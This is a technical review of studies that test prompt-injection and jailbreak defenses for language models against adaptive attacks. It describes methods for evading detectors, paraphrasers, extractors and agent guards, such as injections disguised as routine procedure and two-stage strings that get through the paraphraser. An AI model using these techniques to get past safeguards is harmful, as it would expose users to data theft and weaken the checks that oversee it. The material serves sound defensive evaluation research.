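### An old lesson from image classifiers

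Researchers first saw this failure in defenses for image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. Developers could not make classifiers resist such pictures, so they built detectors to flag them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and defeated them all. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was there.

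One detector was a second neural network that had learned to separate normal pictures of handwritten digits from altered ones. It caught 98% of the altered pictures when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the two networks into a single target. Let $Z_F(x)_j$ be the classifier's score for label $j$ on picture $x$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when the picture looks suspicious. They added one extra label, "adversarial", with the score

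$$
(Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j .
$$

As long as the best ordinary score is positive, the merged network chooses the extra label exactly when the detector flags the picture. A picture that gets a wrong ordinary label has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. An existing gradient attack on the merged network succeeded every time, and the average change needed to the picture rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 on the researchers' distance measure.

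Carlini and Wagner found that including a detector in the attack's objective in the most obvious way often made the attack fail, so the detector looked much stronger than it was.

### Twelve defenses, four kinds of search

Eight years later, developers of language-model defenses were still relying mostly on static attacks, or on general-purpose ones with small budgets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They used four kinds of search, each of which proposes a text, scores the result and revises:

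- Gradient search used GCG, which the team tried on only one defense because it is still unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model had five tries per session, seeing the system's response and a score after each. The team ran 32 sessions per test case and updated the attacker's weights to favor what had scored well.
- Evolutionary search kept a pool of earlier attempts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write improved versions, while another model scored the results from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 queries per case.
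- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The six defenses that either added protective instructions to the prompt or retrained the target model did very badly. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported success rate of 2%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

The other six were detectors. The team tested five of them on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles messages, calendars and files, some of which contain prompt injections. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's task, so evading the guard is not enough. The table shows the results of evolutionary search with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

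| Detector | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the static attack, so a fixed test would have revealed their weakness. PIGuard and MELON show more clearly that fixed tests can mislead, because each had a perfect score against the static attack. PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place.

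A static test can also be too weak to show whether a detector helps. Against GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, even without a detector. Evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a routine step in a company procedure and contained nothing that looked like an attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a classifier could not flag such text without also flagging many real office messages.

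MELON detects injected instructions from the agent's tool calls rather than from the wording of the retrieved text. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarize that text. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the text probably caused it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target, evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. When given a description of the defense, the search found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

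The sixth detector, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the retrieved text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it. In the original tests, the detector missed almost no attacks. Reinforcement learning produced texts that passed this check but still switched the target model to a different task, such as sorting spam instead of judging the tone of a message. The target model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defense.

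People did better than automated evolutionary search on the 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors people because so many took part, but the best of those who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%. A guard that withstands an automated search may still fail against a skilled person.

### Google's tests on Gemini

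An adaptive search can also do worse than a static attack, as Google DeepMind found when it tested its own model, Gemini 2.0. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the model a calendar entry with hidden instructions to copy the user's passport number into the entry, where the attacker could read it. The attacker did not know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same text had to work across 500 test conversations that the search had not used.

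The team ran three automated attacks. In two, language models wrote and improved the attack text, and the third added random tokens that made the harmful action more likely. For the static test, the team developed the texts against an unprotected Gemini and then tried them on the protected one. For the adaptive test, the team developed them with the defense in place. The table gives the best result from the three attacks for seven of the eight defenses. It leaves out the eighth, paraphrasing, which is a purifier.

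| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Markers throughout the retrieved text | 75% | 82% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 6% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini reviews the text and its own response | 44% | 66% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68% | 15% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3% |

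The static attack did better than the adaptive one against two of these defenses. Across all eight defenses and three attacks, adaptation lowered the success rate in 8 of 24 combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defense can make the feedback too noisy to guide the search, even if it doesn't stop the attacks themselves. Carlini and Wagner's poorly chosen objectives had a similar effect. The classifier that read the retrieved text would look fairly strong if tested only with the adaptive attack, which succeeded 15% of the time, but texts developed without the classifier succeeded 68% of the time. A tester should run both kinds of attack and report the higher rate.

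The most robust defense in the table checks only whether Gemini's response makes sense given the user's request. It doesn't take the attacker's text as input, so an attacker can influence it only through that response. McKenzie and colleagues preferred output classifiers for the same reason. The check is presumably less useful for vague requests, since almost any action could be a plausible response to them.

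Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team then attacked Gemini 2.5 directly. The random-token attack almost stopped working, but the best attack still succeeded 54% of the time when it used email and 95% when it used the calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set alone would have misled them. A highly successful attack text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce. All of these tests left out the extra guardrails in Google's public products.

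### Agents that browse the web

By November 2026, researchers were testing guards for agents that click through websites. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built mock pages from ten real sites and added ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. Each pop-up had a button that led to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download, but the link's address did not appear on screen. They tested agents that see only a screenshot and agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields.

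The adaptive attacker knew how the defense worked and could rewrite the pop-up's wording and change the page's background. It had at most ten attempts per page, including the original version. The adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both kinds of agent.

That average is weak evidence about adaptation, because the fixed pages had already succeeded 89% of the time against the unprotected agent with the page list and 92% of the time against the one using only screenshots. Most of the defenses left those rates unchanged, only three lowered them by much, and three detectors never flagged the fixed pages. Several defenses had nearly eliminated attacks in an earlier benchmark where the pop-ups openly stated their harmful purpose.

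| Defense | With page list, fixed | With page list, adaptive | Screenshot only, fixed | Screenshot only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (looks for suspicious screenshots) | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| In-Context Defense (adds examples of careful reasoning) | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which the plain borders around the mock pages often triggered. An attacker who could choose a different background could easily avoid the check. DeAction's protection was less accidental, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs for agents with the page list, and in 5 of 60 for agents using only screenshots.

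### Two defenses that held up better

Adaptive attacks succeed much less often against AttriGuard and SpanGuard, both from 2026. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an idea similar to MELON's. Before a tool call goes through, AttriGuard repeats that step with the same history, but has another model rewrite the retrieved text to turn commands into neutral descriptions. If the agent still makes roughly the same call, the user's request probably explains it. If the call disappears, the retrieved text probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks it. MELON's second run includes the attacker's exact words, which is how an attacker's instructions could get the agent to distinguish the two runs. AttriGuard's second run omits those words, although the rewriting model still reads them.

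No static attack on AgentDojo got past AttriGuard. To test an adaptive attack, He and colleagues modified the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, giving it a description of AttriGuard and feedback on which calls AttriGuard had blocked. With up to 200 attempts per case, the search succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts made no difference in the Gemini test. Every success came from getting the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable way of helping with the user's task.

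The search also attacked older defenses that Nasr and colleagues had already broken, so those results roughly indicate how strong the search was.

| Defense and target model | Adaptive ASR, He and colleagues (200 attempts) | Adaptive ASR, Nasr and colleagues (up to 800) |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 | 82% | 89% |
| PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 | 52% | 71% |
| PIGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 61% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 25% | 96% |
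| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 | 7% | Not tested |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | Not tested |

The two studies used different samples of tasks and apparently different versions of Gemini 2.5, so small gaps between their results mean little, but the gap for MetaSecAlign is too large to dismiss. The smaller budget doesn't explain it, since the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of only 37 queries. The search against AttriGuard was therefore probably weaker than the best available, at least against some defenses. He and colleagues don't report testing attacks by reinforcement learning or by people. They also left out attacks that need no tool call and cases where the user tells the agent to follow whatever the retrieved text says. The search succeeded in only four of 61 cases on Gemini, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

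*SpanGuard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits the retrieved text wherever the next words are surprising given what came before, because injected instructions often break the flow of a document. A small model with about 7 billion parameters then checks each piece separately for instructions that the user's request does not authorize. SpanGuard deletes the piece if the result is positive or unclear. It added about 4 seconds per task, compared with 19 for AttriGuard.

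Wang and colleagues ran two adaptive searches against SpanGuard and AttriGuard. An evolutionary search succeeded 12.9% of the time against SpanGuard and 9.7% against AttriGuard. A greedy search never succeeded against SpanGuard but did 19.4% of the time against AttriGuard. They do not state how many attempts the attacker had or how many cases they tested. These percentages all fit a sample of 31, in which case 9.7% and 19.4% would be three and six successes, too few to rank the two defenses. When they ran AttriGuard with smaller helper models, static attacks got past it 3% to 8% of the time.

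AttriGuard and SpanGuard still did far better than the other defenses facing the same attack searches. PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injected text, failed in about half the cases that Wang and colleagues tested. AttriGuard and SpanGuard seem to have made attacks harder, but their single-digit failure rates may not be the worst case, because outside attackers have not yet tried stronger searches.

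### What makes two robustness figures comparable

A guard can always lower the attack success rate by blocking more inputs. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages, and the success rate of the fixed attack fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector had mostly learned to flag pop-ups, and it flagged 39% of harmless pop-up pages for agents using only screenshots and 77% for agents with the page list, up from 1% for both. To compare guards fairly, a tester should set each one's threshold to block the same share of the same harmless requests before attacking. The guards in the AgentDojo results were not matched this way, so PIGuard's lead over Prompt Guard may partly reflect a stricter threshold.

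The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$
1 - (1 - p)^k .
$$

With $p = 1\%$, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeds about 87% of the time. Real attackers can do better by learning from failed attempts. A budget of ten attempts, as in the web-agent benchmark, is therefore a much milder test than 200 or 800. Researchers also need to report what the attacker has to produce. Nasr and colleagues ran a new search for each AgentDojo case, whereas Google required one text that worked in hundreds of unseen conversations. Google's task is harder, so the same success rate there indicates a stronger attack.

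The formula also applies to mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. An attacker who gets 200 attempts per request would appear to succeed on about 87% of requests without ever obtaining a harmful answer. An automated search may fool the judge faster by learning what it rewards. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defense that trains the target model to keep instructions and data apart, by trying to make the model print a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but showed nothing useful about the defense.

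One of the weakest judges is a program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. Suppose 100 disguised requests lead to 60 refusals, 25 garbled or irrelevant replies and 15 harmful answers. The program would report a success rate of 40%, when the true rate is 15%. Heavier disguises make the error larger because they are more likely to confuse the target model. An attacker who optimizes against such a program may find only prompts that produce nonsense.

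Tests with agents have the same problem when they count a step toward harm as harm. On the fixed web pages, screenshot-only agents protected by SnapGuard reached the attacker's login or permission page 77% of the time but never clicked or typed anything there. The attack success rate is therefore 77% if reaching the page counts as success, but zero if the agent must enter a password or grant permission.

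Where possible, a test should check for an event that the attacker cannot fake. Google counted an attack only if Gemini made the correct function call with the private data, not if it just printed the call. Zhang and colleagues checked the agents' recorded actions and the mock sites' logs. They also ran each page selected by the search three more times, so that one lucky run could not count as a reliable attack.

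Harmful advice leaves no such record, so a test has to rely on a judge. The judge is often a language model, as it was for McKenzie and colleagues, and an attack may fool it too. Nasr and colleagues used a safety classifier as part of the score in some of their searches, but they checked every successful attack by hand before counting it.

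## Can the models that rewrite or trim prompts be attacked?

The developers of purifiers and extractors hope that rewriting or trimming prompts will stop attacks while harmless prompts still work. If $g$ is the purifier or extractor and $m$ is the target model, the attacker needs a prompt $q$ for which $m(g(q))$ is a harmful answer. Researchers have achieved this both with attacks that still work after being changed and by getting the purifier to pass the attack along intact.

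### What rewriting destroys and what it keeps

A string found by GCG usually looks like gibberish. It works because of its exact tokens, so changing even a few often ruins it. The harmful request in front of the string is ordinary language, which keeps its meaning when reworded. Paraphrasing the whole prompt should therefore make the attack about as effective as the plain request.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found roughly this in an early test, reported in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used GCG to find 20-token strings, asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each complete prompt, and gave the paraphrases to three early open chat models. The table shows attack success rates (ASR).

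| Target model | Plain harmful request | With a GCG string | With a GCG string, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing almost exactly canceled the effect of the adversarial string. It did little for Alpaca, which obeyed nearly every harmful request even without the string. The attack success rate on Alpaca fell slightly, from 95% to 88%, because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, has its own safety training and so acted partly as a guard. It sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, and Alpaca then received the refusal instead.

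Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions worse, by roughly 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

Jain and colleagues also tried a gentler purifier, which randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces without changing the letters. It lowered the success rate of GCG strings on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised that of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Safety training mostly covers text split in the usual way, so a purifier that changes the splits can make the target model less likely to refuse. Geh and colleagues exploited this weakness by splitting harmful requests in non-standard ways.

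SmoothLLM, which Robey (2024) presents in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the target model on every copy and goes with the majority of the responses. If each character has a 10% chance of changing and the adversarial string is 100 characters long, the chance that a copy leaves the string untouched is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The attacker's real odds are better because some strings still work after a few changes. At that rate of change, a language model can usually still understand an ordinary sentence.

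The vote makes this difference larger. If an attack works on each altered copy with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it works on at least three of five copies is

$$
\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k} .
$$

This is about 6% for a brittle string with $p = 0.2$ and about 94% for a persuasive story with $p = 0.8$. Voting suppresses attacks that usually break and slightly helps those that usually survive. It also multiplies the computation, because the target model has to answer every copy.

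Later tests include two related purifiers. RA-LLM deletes random tokens instead of altering characters. Semantic Smooth has a language model summarize, paraphrase or spell-check the prompt, so the copies differ in wording more than in spelling.

### Getting a string past the paraphraser

Jain and colleagues anticipated a two-step attack on paraphrasers. The attacker first finds a string that breaks the target model, then finds a prompt that makes the paraphraser return that string. The researchers tested the second step by running GCG on Llama 2 as the paraphraser, and found text that made it return a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who could not see the paraphraser's weights.

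An attacker could defeat a model that rewrites prompts simply by asking. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) counted a model as failing if its output contained the word "purple", which avoids any argument over what counts as harmful. They trained three models never to write the word, used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts before they reached the models, and tried 285 questions that invited the word. The table shows how often the defended models avoided it.

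| Target model | Ordinary GCG strings | Attacker who knows about the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 99.6% | 17.9% |
| Llama, tuned to follow instructions | 100% | 10.2% |

The attacker only added a plain-English request that the paraphraser copy the adversarial string unchanged. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, complied often enough to ruin the defense. This is in effect a prompt injection aimed at the purifier, since the paraphraser follows instructions and reads the attacker's text together with the operator's. A paraphraser trained to ignore instructions in the text might have done better, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

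The attacker in this test had the target model's weights, which GCG needed to find the strings. The word "purple" is harmless, so these percentages do not predict how often the trick would produce dangerous answers. Kim and colleagues point out that checking the output for the word would have stopped every attack. They argue that an input defense has to guess which prompts will lead to a bad output, and an attacker can look for its wrong guesses. Harmful answers are harder to recognize than one word, though, so output checks are less reliable in practice.

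Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, carried out the full two-stage attack on AI agents. The attacker places an instruction $a$ where the agent will read it, such as in a product review. GCG first searches for a string $s_1$ that makes the agent obey $a$. It then searches for a second string $s_2$ that makes the paraphraser $P$ drop $s_2$ and return everything else unchanged:

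$$
P(s_1 + a + s_2) = s_1 + a .
$$

The agent then reads $s_1 + a$, the text that the first search produced for it. The agent and the paraphraser were the same model, and the attacker had its weights.

Zhan and colleagues used 100 test cases, half involving direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and half involving data theft. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the attacker's tools, so a confused reply did not count.

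| Attack | Vicuna-7B agent | Llama 3 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no defense | 56% | 9% |
| Ordinary GCG string, with paraphrasing | 53% | 8% |
| Two-stage attack, with paraphrasing | 79% | 54% |

The first two rows are nearly the same, a pattern Jain and colleagues also found. Paraphrasing removed the benefit of the ordinary string but left the attacker's instruction in place. That still protected the Llama 3 agent, which usually ignored plain instructions in retrieved text, until the attacker also prepared a string for the paraphraser. With 100 cases, each figure could be off by about 10 points, but the jump from 8% to 54% is far larger. White-box access to both models is a strong assumption for a commercial product, but it is more realistic when a company builds its agent and purifier from downloaded models.

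### An extractor that learns which words to keep

An extractor can't follow an instruction to copy a string, because it only masks tokens and doesn't generate text. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main example, IBProtector. It is based on the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory that calls for keeping as little of the input as possible while still keeping enough to predict the right output. For a harmful prompt, the right output is a refusal, which still has to come from the target model, so the extractor should learn to keep the words that reveal the harm and mask the distractions around them.

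IBProtector handles a prompt in three steps:

1. A small language model with 1.1 billion parameters reads the prompt and gives each token $t$ a keep probability $\pi_t$.
2. The extractor samples a mask. It keeps token $t$ with probability $\pi_t$ and masks it otherwise.
3. It replaces every masked token with a period and sends the result, $\tilde X$, to the target model.

In one example, a request for help manipulating stock prices included a gibberish string generated by GCG. The extractor left most of the request readable and scattered periods through the string, and Vicuna refused.

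Training adjusts the extractor to minimize a total loss with three parts:

$$
L = L_{\text{info}} + \alpha\,(L_M + \lambda L_{\text{con}}) .
$$

The first part measures whether the masked prompt still leads to the right response. Let $Y$ be the desired response, a refusal for a harmful prompt and a normal answer for a harmless one. Let $f$ be the target model's probabilities for the next token. Then

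$$
L_{\text{info}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(Y_t \mid \tilde X, Y_{<t}) + \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big[f(\tilde X, Y_{<t}) \,\|\, f(X, Y_{<t})\big] .
$$

The first sum is small when the masked prompt makes the desired response likely. The second sum grows as the target model's predictions for the masked prompt $\tilde X$ differ more from its predictions for the original $X$. Liu and colleagues added the second sum because training on the first alone can damage performance on normal questions.

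The second part, $L_M$, limits how much of the prompt gets through. It compares each keep probability with a fixed sparsity level $r$. A token with keep probability $\pi$ has the cost

$$
c(\pi) = \pi \ln\frac{\pi}{r} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-r} ,
$$

and $L_M$ is the sum of these costs over all the tokens in the prompt.

At the default $r = 0.5$, the $L_M$ penalty for a token with a keep probability of 0.9 is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.529 - 0.161$, or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The penalty is zero at a keep probability of 0.5 and 0.37 again at 0.1. $L_M$ therefore discourages near-certain decisions to keep or drop a token, and the extractor makes them only where they improve $L_{\text{info}}$ enough to outweigh the penalty. Lowering $r$ increases the penalty for keeping tokens. With $r = 0.25$, the penalty for the same 0.9 token is about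 0.95 nats.

The third part, $L_{\text{con}}$, adds up the differences between the keep probabilities of neighboring tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.2, while the same values in alternating order score 0.6. The term favors keeping whole phrases over isolated words. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 1.

When Liu and colleagues filled the gaps with random tokens instead of periods, the success rate of PAIR attacks on Vicuna fell from 19.2% to 2.5%. But the share of harmless trivia questions that the models answered also fell, from 96.5% to 89.6% on Vicuna and from 97.0% to 67.4% on Llama 2. A purifier or extractor can always stop more attacks by garbling more of the prompt, just as a guard can by lowering its threshold.

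### Prepared attacks and adapted ones

Liu and colleagues tested IBProtector and several purifiers on attack prompts prepared against an undefended model, 120 from GCG and 120 from PAIR. They also let PAIR adapt to each defense, with up to 20 rounds of three new prompts for each of 50 harmful requests. These are the results with Vicuna-13B as the target.

| Defense | Prepared GCG attacks | Prepared PAIR attacks | Adapted PAIR attacks | Harmless questions answered |
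|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 87.5% | 92% | 97.8% |
| SmoothLLM (one copy) | 24.2% | 68.3% | 96% | 90.9% |
| RA-LLM | 8.3% | 34.2% | 90% | 95.2% |
| Semantic Smooth | 1.7% | 20.0% | 86% | 95.7% |
| IBProtector | 1.7% | 19.2% | 52% | 96.5% |

Semantic Smooth looks nearly perfect in the first column but nearly useless in the third. GCG attacks at the level of tokens, which all four defenses change, while PAIR attacks at the level of meaning. For example, PAIR might wrap a request to break into a database in a story about activists exposing a government cover-up, and the story survives when the prompt is misspelled or reworded.

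Semantic Smooth stopped most of the PAIR prompts that were prepared in advance. Liu and colleagues ran it with summarization. A summary probably drops much of the story and states the request more bluntly, which makes it easier to refuse. An attacker who adapts sees the refusals and can keep revising the prompt until the summary includes the misleading part. An attacker using PAIR doesn't need to know that a purifier is there, because PAIR treats the purifier and the target model as a single system.

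IBProtector was the only one of the four defenses that clearly slowed PAIR down. The average number of rounds rose from about 6 to about 16, and the attack's success rate fell to 52% (26 of 50 requests). With so few requests, the true rate could be from about 38% to 65%. The prepared and adapted tests used different samples, so the difference between their success rates, 19.2% and 52%, only roughly measures how much adaptation helped. IBProtector's results were less impressive on Llama 2, where adapted PAIR attacks succeeded 52% of the time without a defense and 36% with it. That difference is eight requests and could be partly due to chance.

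The comparison also favors IBProtector in some ways. Liu and colleagues trained it on 400 other PAIR prompts, 400 GCG prompts and 400 trivia questions, while the purifiers had no such training. They also ran SmoothLLM with a single copy, which removes the vote. More copies would probably not have helped much, since a vote does little against attacks that usually survive, and IBProtector still did better than versions with more copies. IBProtector also worked against attack methods it had not trained on, reducing the combined success rate of three of them against Vicuna from 88.6% to 18.9%.

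Liu and colleagues also report that IBProtector helps against requests written in cipher, but they applied it before encoding the text. A real defender receives the text already encoded, so this result is little evidence that IBProtector would help in practice.

The method of counting successful attacks is a more serious problem. A response counted as a jailbreak if it lacked phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and this method can mistake irrelevant replies for harmful ones. One PAIR prompt for Llama 2 asked how a content creator could reach a larger audience, and Llama 2 gave ordinary marketing advice, which would count as a successful attack. With IBProtector in front, Llama 2 received a prompt full of periods, called it unclear and potentially harmful, and declined to help, which would count as a successful defense. By this method, the prepared PAIR attacks on undefended Llama 2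 succeeded 67.5% of the time. When GPT-4 rated the same responses for harm, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, the average was only 1.6. Vicuna's average was 3.0 without a defense and 1.5 with IBProtector, so the extractor did make Vicuna's responses less harmful.

An attacker could also design a stronger attack than PAIR by exploiting the extractor's internals, which PAIR does not use. Training IBProtector requires gradients that run from the target model's response back through the mask. Sampling a mask is a yes-or-no step with no gradient, so Liu and colleagues used a standard approximation. An attacker with the weights could use the same approximation to search for strings that get high keep probabilities and steer the target model. The random masks would make the search noisier, though averaging over several masks should reduce the noise. Liu and colleagues did not try this,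 so 52% is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

### A retest by the developers of a rival

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same defenses on other models with a newer attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers jailbreak strategies by itself and needs only the target model's replies. The attack had up to 20 rounds per request to adapt to each defense, using requests from the HarmBench collection. The paper's own purifier, also called EvoDefense, uses a classifier to flag unsafe requests. A second model then replaces each flagged request with a summary of the task, a list of its risks and advice on how to respond.

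The last column measures damage to ordinary use. It shows how often another language model preferred Vicuna's answers to those of an old OpenAI model.

| Defense | Qwen-7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna's answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 40.3% | 38.4% | 45.3% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM (one copy) | 26.3% | 21.3% | 22.8% | 23.8% | 25.4% |
| RA-LLM | 10.3% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 18.8% | 23.8% |
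| Semantic Smooth | 30.3% | 9.7% | 25.6% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| IBProtector | 29.7% | 12.8% | 17.8% | 36.9% | 54.8% |
| EvoDefense | 6.3% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 71.4% |

IBProtector no longer had a large lead in this test. Averaged over the four target models, attacks succeeded about 24% of the time against IBProtector and SmoothLLM and 25% against Semantic Smooth, compared with 39% when there was no defense. IBProtector helped a lot on Llama 3 and hardly at all on Qwen. RA-LLM, which had failed against PAIR in the earlier test, had a lower average attack success rate than the other three. This is partly because deleting random words disrupts all requests, not only harmful ones, and Vicuna's answers to ordinary instructions became far worse.

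The last column also shows that IBProtector can harm normal use. Liu and colleagues found almost no harm, but they tested it on short trivia questions from the collection they had used for training, and they counted only refusals. On more varied instructions, IBProtector lowered the share of preferred answers from 72% to 55% for Vicuna and from 93% to 71% for Mistral, but by less than one percentage point for Llama 3 and GPT-5.

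This retest has its own biases. Li and colleagues trained IBProtector with attacks on only 80 requests, whereas the original was trained on 800 attack prompts. They also trained EvoDefense partly on prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, the attack they then used to rank the defenses. Liu and colleagues had likewise trained IBProtector on prompts from PAIR before testing it with PAIR, and in both papers the developers' own system performed best.

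Li and colleagues also report that IBProtector can make a model less safe, which they call instability. In a test with prepared prompts from an older attack, AutoDAN, the success rate on Llama 3 rose from 5.0% without a defense to 34.1% with IBProtector. But it also rose to 37.8% with Self Defense, which has another copy of the model check whether a finished answer is harmful. Such a check can only block answers, so it shouldn't raise the success rate. The undefended run probably differed from the others in some other way, which makes this comparison weak evidence that extractors make models easier to attack.

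An extractor only highlights the harm and relies on the target model to refuse, so its success depends heavily on the target. Prepared PAIR attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 30.6% of the time without a defense and 18.8% with IBProtector. For GPT-5, the rate fell from 13.1% to 5.6%. Li and colleagues had trained the extractor with Llama 2 as its target, yet it also reduced attacks on these newer models. They ran the adapted attacks only on the four small open models.

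### A purifier that looks for commands

The two-stage attack on paraphrasers worked because the attacker's two goals were compatible. One string could steer the agent while another got that string through the paraphraser. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make those goals conflict in *PISanitizer*, a purifier that removes prompt injections from long documents, such as reports and web pages, before the target model reads them.

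PISanitizer gives the document to a small open model and tells it to follow any instructions it finds there. This is the opposite of what most defenses do, but the small model has no tools and writes only one token. While producing that token, the model gives each token in the document a set of attention weights, which indicate how strongly the document token influences the output. A model has many layers, each with many attention heads that compute their own weights. If $a_k^{lh}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $k$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the token's score is

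$$
s_k = \max_{l} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh} .
$$

Taking the maximum over layers preserves a strong signal in one layer that averaging could hide. PISanitizer then smooths the scores along the document, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the highest-scoring group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to five times in case the attacker has hidden several instructions. A clean document usually contains no command to follow, so no group of tokens should exceed the threshold.

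PISanitizer puts the attacker in a dilemma, because the more forcefully the injected text commands a model, the more attention it attracts and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six kinds of task, with 100 documents each and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Injections strengthened with GCG succeeded 82% to 100% of the time without a defense and 0% to 2% with PISanitizer. On questions that required combining several documents, the target model's score fell from 0.59 to 0.12 under attack, and PISanitizer brought it back to 0.56. Cleaning a document of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds. Geng and colleagues report that the method also withstood strong adaptive attacks. That would make it an exception among the purifiers covered here, though outside attackers may do better than its developers did.

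A similar conflict once seemed to protect perplexity filters, which reject improbable text, but it came largely from the limits of GCG. When Jain and colleagues tried to make GCG produce fluent strings, the attack grew weaker as they put more weight on fluency. They concluded that such filters might be hard to evade even with white-box access. Two years later, Zhan and colleagues got past a perplexity filter with a different search, which builds a readable string one token at a time. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 61% against the Llama 3 agent.

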